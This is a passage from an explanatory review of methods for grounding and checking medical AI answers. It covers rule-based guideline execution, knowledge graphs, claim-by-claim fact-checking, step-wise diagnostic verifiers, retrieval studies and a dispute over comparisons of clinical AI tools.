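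The team also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 short case descriptions, which oncologists had based on real patients. A model extracted the facts from each description and the solver applied the rules. The researchers compared the results with the recommendations that followed from a clinician-validated reading of the guideline. Precision ($P$), the share of the system's recommendations that were right, averaged 89.4%. Recall ($R$), the share of the right recommendations that the system made, averaged 76.6%. The usual combined score is

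$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.894 \times 0.766}{0.894 + 0.766} \approx 0.825,$$

or 82.5%. The combined figure hides the imbalance between the two. In 12 of the 20 cases the system missed at least one recommendation, and in seven of those it missed the same one. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to facts that the model overlooked or added while reading the case, not to the rules. The cases also triggered only about 64% of the rules, which leaves the rest untested.

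Missing information is another problem, because the solver treats any fact absent from its input as false. One rule recommends a pancreatic CT for people who have an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. If the record never mentions jaundice, the solver treats the patient as not having it. In the ostravacin example, a rule against combining the antibiotic with the woman's heart drug would do nothing if her record omitted that drug. Gupta and colleagues say that clinicians would have to oversee any practical use to distinguish "absent" from "unknown", and that the system is not ready for clinical integration.

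### Dividing the work between model and program

MedDEx, a system released in October 2026, makes the division of labour more explicit. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, split treatment planning into three stages:

$$(\hat{s}, e) = \text{Read}(x), \qquad s = \hat{s} \cup F(e), \qquad O = \text{Execute}(s), \qquad y = \text{Write}(x, s, G_O).$$

In the read stage, a language model uses the patient's record, $x$, to fill in a form with fixed choices, $\hat{s}$, and list the raw findings, $e$. In the execute stage, a program computes the values the guideline derives from those findings, $F(e)$, such as cancer stage, adds them to the form, and follows the guideline's decision tree to the permitted options, $O$. In the write stage, the model drafts the plan, $y$, using only the guideline text for those options, $G_O$.

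In one of the lung cancer cases, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The model recorded these findings. The program then computed the stage as T1bN1M0, where T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread, and selected the branch for treatment after surgery. The model wrote a plan for at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's doctor had done. An older system that also selects branches by rule recorded the cancerous lymph node as cancer-free.

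Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three collections of cases. The table compares the results of MedDEx with Qwen3-8B, one of their models, to the results of giving that model the cases directly.

| Test | What counts as right | Direct prompting | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, conclusion | The guideline tree's conclusion | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| MedGUIDE | The correct multiple-choice option | 68.8% | 69.7% |
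| LungCURE, staging (Chinese / English) | The exact stage | 2.3% / 3.4% | 30.3% / 31.9% |
| LungCURE, plan from record (Chinese / English) | Agreement with the treating doctor's plan | 53.4% / 49.6% | 53.9% / 55.8% |

The gain on MEGA-CDP is large, and was larger with a second model, Llama 3.1 (92.2% against 74.3%). But the reference answers in that test are the end points of its decision trees, and Lu and colleagues compiled the MedDEx rules from the same trees. The 96.3% therefore measures how faithfully the system follows a given tree, not whether the tree suits the patient. On MedGUIDE the gain was under one point (2.6 points with Llama), because the rules often leave several options open and the model must still choose. On LungCURE, which compares answers with doctors' actual decisions, the first model gained almost nothing in Chinese and about six points in English, while the other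 two models tested gained 12 to 21 points.

Staging accuracy is low even though a program computes the stage by fixed rules. MedDEx found the exact stage in only 18% to 32% of cases across all the models and languages. The stage is right only if all three of its parts (T, N and M) are right, and each depends on what the model extracted. In one set-up, T was correct in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%, but all three were correct together in only 27%. If the model doesn't extract a positive lymph node, the calculator will compute the stage as if the patient had none.

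Two experiments separate the quality of the rules from the quality of their input. In the first, Lu and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and made the input worse. The program selected the expected treatment branch in 67.0% of cases when it had the full form and the stage calculator, but in 24.7% when it had a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. In the second, the rules and the model received identical patient facts and the correct stage. The rules selected the expected branch in 79.9% of cases, and the model did so in 59.5% with the best prompting method. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise its overall score, and adding nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4%. So these models often misapplied a guideline even when they had the right facts. Rules largely prevent this error, but they don't help when the patient's record has been misread.

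Such a misreading can be hard to notice afterwards. For cancer that has spread, the program first looks for a mutation that a drug can target. If it finds none, it moves on to the branches for tumours without one. So if the model overlooks a mutation, the patient gets a plan that follows the guideline perfectly but comes from the wrong branch. Misreading the stage matters less. Removing the stage calculator cut exact staging from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with doctors' plans fell by only 1.3 points, presumably because neighbouring stages often lead to the same treatment.

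All the models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading general-purpose models. A stronger model might follow the written guideline well enough to remove much of the advantage. Lu and colleagues used two leading models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to write the code for the rules. They reviewed that code themselves, without a clinical panel, and state that their checks are not an independent clinical validation.

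### Who checks the rules

Review by hand becomes harder as the number of rules grows. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned 841 guidelines, most of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, into 2,793 small programs. GPT-5.4 extracted the recommendations and rewrote them as decision trees. The validation was entirely automated. The same model judged whether each tree was complete, clear and supported by its guideline, and rejected about a quarter of them. Further tests confirmed that the code ran and matched the trees.

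A rule about collecting urine from children passed all the checks despite containing an error. The guideline calls for a catheter when a reliable clean-catch sample is unavailable, but the program can then recommend both methods. Shen and colleagues found the error by comparing the rule with its source. They had also rerun the programs on nearly 10,000 stored cases and reproduced every stored output, but this shows only that the code is consistent with itself. One targeted check is not enough to estimate an error rate for the other 2,792 programs.

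MedGuideX uses these programs to write practice questions and trains a small model on the answers. Many of the questions ask how the advice would change if one fact about the patient were different. On guidelines kept out of the training, the trained model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% for the untrained model and 64.3% for a version trained on questions answered straight from guideline text. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, supplied the answers that counted as right. The rules are evidently useful for training, but MedGuideX does not run the programs when a doctor asks a question, so the doctor cannot inspect the rule behind an answer and nothing forces the model to follow it. Two automated judges accepted the stated reasoning in only about 60% of the answers, so some of the right actions came with faulty reasons.

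Knowledge graphs are a looser kind of intermediate representation. A graph stores facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as "patients with hyperuricaemia (high uric acid) – use with caution – diuretics". Fonseka and Jha (*Repair Before Reinforce*, 2026) automatically extracted graphs on diabetes and a stomach disorder and used them to train models. They had a language model judge which failures called for more training and which pointed to a bad triple to remove. The trained models then answered 100% of the simplest test questions correctly, but this result covers only the questions that remained after the cleaning.

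Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, relied more on people. Three models extracted about 95,000 triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines, and repeated expert review and standardisation reduced these to 15,636. The team then added triples from a 2024 guideline, bringing the total to 34,672. A program had scored the added triples but no expert had reviewed them one by one, so more than half of the finished graph relies on automatic scoring. When experts labelled a sample of 1,888 triples from the 2024 guideline, they found 859 wrong.

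The system keeps doubtful triples and gives each a quality score,

$$Q = 0.3 \times \text{fit} + 0.7 \times \text{evidence}.$$

Fit measures how well the triple matches the graph's expected terms and relations. Evidence normally combines human review, agreement among the extracting models and the number of supporting passages, with human review counting for half. Only agreement among models was available for the labelled sample from the 2024 guideline. The score ranked a randomly chosen correct triple above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time. That helps to order the evidence but is a weak substitute for review. Even among the new triples that fitted the graph best, only 47.6% were correct.

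Some of the wrong triples had lost a condition. In 57 of the 859, a statement that held only for a certain group of patients or stage of disease had become a general one. Hu and colleagues warn that these errors may carry substantial clinical risk. Triples have no natural place for conditions, which are the main content of a rule. The system partly compensates by also retrieving passages from the guideline. When asked which drugs people with hyperuricaemia should use with caution, it found a passage that advises caution with diuretics in these patients and rules them out in patients with gout.

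With the graph and passages together, the share of answers that missed the required knowledge entirely fell from 16.3% to 5.3%, and the share that conflicted with the guideline fell from 16.3% to 2.7%, compared with the same model working alone. Two diabetes clinicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, also rated the full system higher, at 4.68 out of 5 against 4.21. The first two results probably overstate the benefit, because Hu and colleagues built the questions from facts already in the graph, and because one model, GLM-4-Plus, helped to extract the facts, wrote the answers and judged them. Although the graph always contained the answer, 16 answers missed the required fact, and in 15 of these the search had failed to retrieve it.

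Hu and colleagues designed the graph to be maintained gradually. Experts raise a triple's score when they confirm it and remove the triple when they find it wrong. So far, they have reviewed the triples from the original collection but not those from the 2024 guideline, so the newest advice in the graph is also the least checked.

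## The case for checking each answer in several steps

A committee can approve a guideline, and a clinician can correct the rules drawn from it, but both do this before the model writes its answer, so neither can catch errors in the answer. The model can misuse a good passage by applying one patient group's dose to another, or by filling a gap from memory. Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, launched its AI tool with the claim that hallucination was impossible, yet it warns that generative AI in general can add plausible-sounding information that does not come from the source (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

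Supporters of checking the answer conclude that the final check should be of the text the doctor will read. This check needs only that text, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial model whose inner workings it cannot see or change. It can also catch a mistake whether the search or the writing caused it. Supporters don't expect better models to make checking unnecessary, because a model's output always depends partly on chance. They use several steps because looking for evidence behind a claim, redoing a calculation, and deciding whether an answer is safe enough to show require different checks.

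### From answer to claims and back

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a system that checks answers about cancer treatment one claim at a time. It draws on guidelines for prostate and breast cancer and works in five steps:

1. A program fetches the seven guideline passages most similar to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
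2. The model splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the program runs a new search and fetches seven passages. The model reads them and labels the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites every claim it labelled false and judges the new version, for up to three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims in place.

The new search in step 3 can fix the failure in the earlier example of the invented antibiotic ostravacin, where the first search found the adult dose but missed the kidney adjustment. Searching for the claim "a woman with a clearance of 25 should take 500 mg twice a day" gives the system a second chance to find the missing passage. In the tests, searching again for each claim caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than reusing the original passages.

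The system also treats the doctor's question as a source. No guideline says that this woman is 78, so a verifier that checked the answer only against guidelines might label her age false.

Vladika and colleagues had to choose between catching more errors and raising fewer false alarms. With no worked examples in its instructions, the model flagged 44% of the wrong claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it flagged 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. They chose the four-example version, reasoning that the rewriting step can dismiss a false alarm but no later step would catch an error the check missed. They also tried combining several verdicts from the model on each claim, but dropped this because it caught fewer of the wrong claims.

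### How many errors it catches

The team tested the finished system on four sets of questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for all the writing and judging. A radiation oncologist on the team wrote the first two sets from the guidelines. The third consists of real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields decide on a cancer patient's treatment. Another group wrote the fourth set, on neurology, for an earlier study.

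| | Prostate cancer, used for tuning | Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Wrong claims flagged (sensitivity) | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Correct claims left alone (specificity) | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Hallucinations flagged | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
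| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The 78% in the first column is the least informative sensitivity figure, because the team refined its instructions on those same questions. On the other three sets, the system flagged about half of the wrong claims and rarely raised false alarms. A flag therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that a claim is correct.

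The row on hallucinations looks worse still, but it rests on very few cases. Vladika and colleagues counted hallucinations separately from other inaccuracies. In the three cancer sets, hallucinations made up only 1% or 2% of the claims, or roughly four, eight and four cases, so catching one more would have raised the tumour-board figure from 25% to about 50%. The neurology answers contained almost none. The errors the system caught included wrong drug doses and mix-ups between treatment procedures, which can injure someone.

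The abstract gives a much higher hallucination detection rate, up to 80%. That figure comes from a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the 50 tuning questions. Detection rates were far lower on every set of new questions.

The tumour-board result is the strongest argument for the method, because half of the answers improved and the cases came from real patients. Vladika and colleagues explain that a guideline passage usually answered the other questions directly, so the first draft was often already right, while the tumour-board cases matched no single passage and left more to correct. But the system still missed more than half of the wrong claims in the tumour-board set, so an improved answer could still contain errors. One medically trained scientist, working under supervision, rated the tumour-board answers, whereas four independent, blinded physicians rated the answers to the 60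 new cancer questions. The preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (2025), reported 80 tumour-board cases, with 40% of answers improved and 6% made worse. The published version reports 40 cases, yet both versions count 519 claims.

Some answers got worse because the second search returned less relevant passages or because the model made a new mistake while correcting an old one. When the system wrongly flagged a correct claim in the tumour-board set, the rewriting step made the claim false 17% of the time.

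None of these ratings measured harm. The closest measure comes from an automated judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the answers to the tuning questions on seven qualities. For GPT-4o's answers, the score for avoiding medical harm was 95 out of 100 before the check and 94 after it, and the score for correctness stayed at 66. The human rater found that 20% of those answers improved and 8% got worse. Either GPT-4.1's scoring was too coarse to detect the changes, or most of them did not matter much.

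### A check is only as good as the model that runs it

Vladika and colleagues repeated the test on the 50 tuning questions with six other models, each of which wrote and checked its own answers. Three were versions with further training on medical text.

| Model | Wrong claims flagged | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 83% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 20% | 8% |
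| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 56% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B (medical) | 55% | 24% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 20% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 33% | 4% | 10% |

With OpenBioLLM, checking did more harm than good. That model hallucinated most often, in 11% of its claims, and was also the worst at checking. A hospital could avoid this by having a stronger model check a weaker one's answers, but the second model would catch fewer errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

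The team also compared claim-by-claim checking with a simpler method called self-refine, in which the model criticises its own answer as a whole and then revises it. They used AMEGA, a test with 20 patient cases and 1,337 scoring criteria drawn from medical guidelines. Claim-by-claim checking raised the scores of all 16 models they tried. But self-refine raised GPT-4o's score more, from 25.4 to 28.3, compared with 26.5 for claim-by-claim checking. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, did better with claim-by-claim checking, scoring 24.6 compared with 21.0 for self-refine. On three recent Gemini models, the results were too close to show which method was better.

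One likely reason for GPT-4o's result is that AMEGA gives points for each thing a good answer should contain. Self-refine can add a missing recommendation, while the claim-by-claim system can only correct what the answer already includes. This explanation is an inference that Vladika and colleagues did not test. The difference between the methods matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

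The AMEGA scores are also a poor basis for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 16.0, below Llama 3.2 3B at 20.2, although Gemini is far more capable. Vladika and colleagues suggest this happened because they had tuned their instructions for OpenAI's models. If wording alone can make a leading model score below a tiny one, differences in how well the instructions suited each model may also partly explain the finding that smaller models gain most from checking.

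All this uses about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) as writing the first answer. It also makes the doctor wait longer.

In return, the doctor gets a link from each claim to a guideline passage. When a model chose the passage, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time. In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues found that clinicians trusted treatment advice much more when it was shown as separate claims, each tied to a guideline, than when it came with more traditional explanations. More trust helps patients when the advice is right. But if the verifier misses half of the wrong claims, the doctor will sometimes see an error in the same reassuring format as everything else.

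### When splitting removes the condition

Most of these checkers are based on FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring how much of a long text is accurate. Later work applied it mainly to encyclopaedia articles and news, where splitting the text into separate claims does little harm. If a biography gives someone's place of birth, that claim is true or false whatever sentence it came from. Medical advice usually holds only for certain patients, and splitting can separate the advice from the description of those patients, which may be in another clause or several sentences earlier.

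Suppose the model correctly tells the doctor, "Because her clearance is below 30, give 250 mg of ostravacin twice a day." A careless split produces two claims, "her clearance is below 30" and "the dose of ostravacin is 250 mg twice a day". The verifier looks up the second claim, finds the standard adult dose of 500 mg and labels the claim false. The rewriting step then changes the dose to 500 mg, an overdose for this patient. Conversely, if the model had recommended 500 mg, a split that left out her clearance would produce "the dose of ostravacin is 500 mg twice a day", which the guideline supports. *MedSNIP* (2026) describes this second danger, that a recommendation can be true in general but wrong for the patient in the question.

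One remedy is to keep the condition inside each claim, as in "for patients with a clearance below 30, the dose is 250 mg twice a day". The splitter must then handle the hypothetical advice, instructions addressed to "you", and pronouns referring to something two sentences earlier that appear in medical answers. A splitter made for medical text can recover up to three times as many usable claims as a general one, and it produces fewer claims that are too vague to check, such as "it should be taken daily".

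*MedSNIP* replaces the single claim with a "snippet", a group of clinically related clauses, so that the verifier judges the dose, the condition and the reason for it together. But a verdict of "false" on a snippet with four facts doesn't show the doctor which fact is wrong, and a verifier may pass a snippet in which only one number is wrong. There is no agreed best size for a unit. Scores for factual accuracy change markedly with the splitting method, the collection that the verifier searches and the model that judges, so "95% of claims supported" may measure quite different things in two products.

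The system of Vladika and colleagues has some protection because it uses the question as a source, so the verifier can identify which patient a claim concerns. This does not help with a condition that appeared only in the answer.

### Scoring a diagnosis step by step

An agent is a language model that works through a task in stages and decides at each stage what to do next. A diagnostic agent might read a patient's history, ask for the results of a physical examination, order blood tests and a scan, and then name a disease. Checking only the diagnosis would ignore most of the evidence about whether the agent reached it sensibly.

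*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a verifier that outputs the probability that a diagnosis is right. A hospital could use this probability to decide when the system should abstain or pass the case to a doctor.

GLEAN first finds a guideline for the disease that the agent named. At each step, a model acting as judge reads the guideline and what has happened so far, and answers yes or no to whether the step agrees with the guideline. GLEAN takes the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and computes

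$$s_t = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

It then converts each score to log-odds, which are positive when "yes" is more likely and negative when "no" is, and adds them up, halving the weight of earlier steps each time:

$$S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.5^{\,T-t} \, \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for the history, 0.4 for the physical examination, 0.8 for the blood tests and 0.95 for the scan. Their weighted contributions are about 0.27, −0.10, 0.69 and 2.94, and the unrounded values sum to 3.81. The scan has eight times the weight of the history. That is reasonable for diseases that a scan can confirm, but it could be a weakness when the decisive fact is in the history.

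A sum of 3.81 has no meaning for a doctor yet. In the last stage, GLEAN turns it into a probability,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wS_T+b)}},$$

with $w$ and $b$ fitted to 100 earlier cases in which the right diagnosis was known. The aim is calibration, which means that among diagnoses given a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out to be right.

The tests used hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Zhang, Seedat and colleagues collected 2,000 attempted diagnoses for each of two Qwen models, half right and half wrong. They then added the parts of GLEAN one at a time. The figures below are for the smaller model and show how often a correct diagnosis received a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

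| Verifier | Correct diagnosis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Model asked whether its answer is right | 65% |
| With the agent's steps added | 69% |
| With a guideline added | 79% |
| With scores added up over the steps | 85% |
| With calibration | 86% |

Calibration barely changed the ranking, but it cut the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate from 22 percentage points to under 4. A threshold for abstaining is meaningful only if this gap is small.

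The guideline contributed the largest single gain, and more detailed versions helped more. The otherwise complete system ranked the correct diagnosis higher 63% of the time with an empty placeholder instead of the guideline, 76% with a short abstract, and 86% with the full text. Checking an answer therefore still requires good sources. Without them, a verifier relies on what the model learned in training, which may be what caused the error.

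GLEAN can also consult three guidelines instead of one. When it is uncertain, it fetches another guideline on the same disease and scores the agent's steps against guidelines for two competing diagnoses. For example, the score for cholecystitis falls if the steps fit pancreatitis equally well. With all these features on, the larger model's correct diagnoses ranked higher than its incorrect ones 96% of the time.

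A hospital might let the system act on the highest-scoring half of the diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor. In this test, about 11% of the diagnoses in that half were wrong, which is much better than the 50% in the whole sample but still one in nine. The proportion would differ in practice, because no hospital would use an agent that is wrong half the time. The calibration would also need refitting to the error rate of the agent the hospital did use.

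The scores can also help choose among several attempts. When the larger model diagnosed each patient 16 times and GLEAN picked the attempt with the highest score, accuracy rose from 59% to 78%. Taking the most common answer instead gave 70%, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the agent's attempts alongside GLEAN's scores and rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. They said the scores helped them see where to look, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors with the scores than without them. Both models were small by current standards. Every patient had one of three diseases, so the study did not test the verifier on open-ended diagnosis of new patients.

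### Searching only when unsure

A system can also use the model's uncertainty to determine when to search for evidence. The model answers from memory when its uncertainty is low, and the system searches only when the model would otherwise abstain. This saves time and keeps irrelevant passages from leading the model away from a correct answer.

A design that searches only when the model abstains depends on the model abstaining at the right moments. In the comparison by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini abstained far less often than GPT-5-mini and made many more errors, so this design would have searched less for the model that needed it more. GLEAN has a milder form of this problem, because a wrong diagnosis with a very high score never triggers its extra checks. A calibrated score from a separate verifier is probably a safer trigger than the model's own abstention, but the verifier has to run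 every time.

### Checks sold as separate products

By November 2026, companies were selling such checks as separate products. MDCalc, which publishes calculators for medical risk scores, has launched CrossCover, a program that sits between the clinician and an AI application. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), the program removes from the clinician's question any details that could identify the patient. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the application's answer with established medical evidence to catch invented guidance.

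MDCalc argues that a language model sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, and that it can make serious mistakes on tasks clinicians assume are simple, such as calculating a risk score. The company's chief executive, an emergency doctor, illustrates the danger of a fluent answer with a case involving a human trainee. A 65-year-old man slips on ice, hits his head and briefly loses consciousness. The trainee reports that he is "negative" on the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist for deciding who needs a scan, and wants to send him home. But the rule treats an age of 65 or over as a high-risk sign, so the man needs a scan. An ordinary program that receives his age and applies the rule will not make that mistake, and it costs almost nothing to run. For scores and doses, such a program is a better check than another language model, provided it receives the right facts.

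Doximity, an American company that makes AI tools for doctors, sells a narrower check that covers only drug doses. Hughes (2026) reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that the tool outperformed general-purpose models, some of which made dangerous dosing errors, in research Doximity released in October 2026. Doximity ran the comparison itself and competes with the companies whose models did worse, so someone else needs to confirm the size of the advantage. Doses are still a sensible thing to check, because a dose is a number with a unit and a drug reference gives the permitted range, so a program can compare the two without interpreting much prose.

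Yesil cautions that an outside filter adds a step to the doctor's work and can be no better than the databases it uses. Health systems are debating whether to buy such filters or build the checks into the patient's electronic record. The choice affects which errors a check can find. In the ostravacin case, a filter given only the question and the answer would miss the heart drug, but a check inside the record could find it.

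## Whether strong general models still need grounding

Curated sources, checked rules and layered checks take up editors' and clinicians' time, need extra computing and make doctors wait longer for answers. They are hard to justify if the best general-purpose models rarely make the errors they catch. Two claims support the view that strong models need these safeguards less. The first is that these models now go wrong mainly in their reasoning, which a retrieved passage does not fix. The second is that retrieved passages are often irrelevant and can lead a model away from an answer it would have got right without them.

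### Errors that a library cannot fix

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on medical tasks. General-purpose models avoided hallucination in 76.6% of answers, compared with 51.3% for models with extra training on medical text. Of the remaining hallucinations, 64% to 72% came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

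In one part of the study, physicians marked up replies about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. One reply misreported the patient's pulse. The correct finding was in the case report given to the model, so no guideline or textbook could have supplied it.

This is only a limited argument against grounding. The medical models in the study had extra training, whereas a clinical tool such as OpenEvidence searches for evidence when someone asks a question, so we can learn little about search from the 25-point gap. About a third of the remaining errors did not come from reasoning, and a wrong dose recalled from memory can injure someone even if such errors are a small share of the total. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that letting a model search reduced hallucinations, as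 did having it reason step by step. Finally, reasoning errors are a much stronger argument against retrieving passages than against using executable rules like those in MedDEx, which take over part of the reasoning.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Yale, is the most detailed test of the second claim. It used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question with and without retrieval. The search covered textbooks, guidelines from nine organisations, 23.9 million research articles and nearly 30 million Wikipedia passages, and returned 16 passages per question. Eighteen medical students and junior doctors then checked the passages and answers against lists of facts that an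 adequate answer must contain.

Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Retrieval lowered the share of answers without factual errors from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and used them in its answer.

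Retrieval's effect on omissions is more worrying, because most severe errors are omissions. When the search missed a required fact, retrieval lowered Llama's coverage of such facts from 46.7% to 39.4% and GPT-4o's from 58.1% to 56.4%. The models were leaving out facts they would have mentioned from memory. When the search found the fact and the model cited the passage, coverage rose by three to five points.

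Kim, Sohn and colleagues then had each model answer from memory first, and used the reasoning in that answer as the search query instead of the original question. They also used a second model, trained on the experts' judgments, to discard passages that lacked the needed information. The table shows accuracy on 2,374 new multiple-choice questions for nine models, ordered by how well they did alone.

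| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
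| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Conventional retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. Improved retrieval always beat conventional retrieval, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models got better and disappeared for the top two. GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower with improved retrieval than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,278 published clinical cases, conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points, from 85.4% to 80.4%, and improved retrieval recovered four of those points. Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information in these collections, so relevant passages add little and irrelevant ones can still mislead the models.

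This is good evidence that adding search can make a strong model worse, but weaker evidence that a strong model has nothing to gain from it. The questions mostly tested established knowledge, whereas the usual reasons for retrieval are new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and the patient's record. The filter that chose passages for GPT-5.4 was also a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the table, and it agreed only moderately with the experts. A better filter might have changed the result. In Vollmer and colleagues' German guideline benchmark, GPT-5 hallucinated much less often with the guideline than without it, but the system searched a single document that was sure to cover the questions. The size and quality of the collection probably matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

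The study also has limited evidence on dangerous errors. On 2,019 real dermatology consultations, improved retrieval raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B put a correct diagnosis first by 10.5 points, to 54.7%. Dermatologists reviewed 40 of these cases and found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six with no retrieval, six with conventional retrieval and six with improved retrieval. The gain in accuracy didn't visibly reduce the most serious misses, though 40 cases are too few to rule out a benefit.

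### A much-cited fall in accuracy

A smaller study is often cited as proof that retrieval can backfire. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on when dental patients need antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. The models received passages from a 2021 American Heart Association guideline and answered 28 true-or-false questions based on it. For three of the models, an earlier study provided results without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both ways, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the guideline than without it.

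Neither drop was statistically significant. When the instructions began by telling the model that it was an experienced dentist, Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without, though that difference wasn't significant either. These data therefore can't show that retrieval did harm. *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), a letter to the journal, nevertheless treats the decline as real, although it makes a sound point that results depend on the whole set-up, including the instructions and the search settings. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites the decline, alongside a radiology study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations.

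The scoring may also have penalised caution, because it counted uncertain answers and refusals as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though it answered 96% of the questions the same way in all five runs. It may often have given an uncertain answer or refused when the passages did not settle the question, as a system that may answer only from its source should, but the study did not test this explanation.

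### A study that put general models ahead

Doctors usually choose between finished products rather than deciding whether a given model has retrieval. Two comparisons of such products in 2026 reached opposite results.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from two public tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria written by doctors. The general-purpose models scored higher, and the clinical tools did worse on completeness, communication, awareness of context and some aspects of safety.

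*Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the study in June 2026, which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*, the published study used 500 exam questions, 500 clinical scenarios and 100 real queries from clinicians. The general models did better on all three. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the researchers added the real queries after peer reviewers noted that general models may have trained on the answers to the public tests. A panel of three AI models had graded the public tests. Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real queries, with three physicians rating each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and avoidance of harm without knowing which system had written it.

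Both companies objected. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, citing "irredeemable methodological flaws", above all the use of tests whose answers the general models might have seen. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and could not be reproduced, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answer. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who led the work at NYU Langone, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and institution required.

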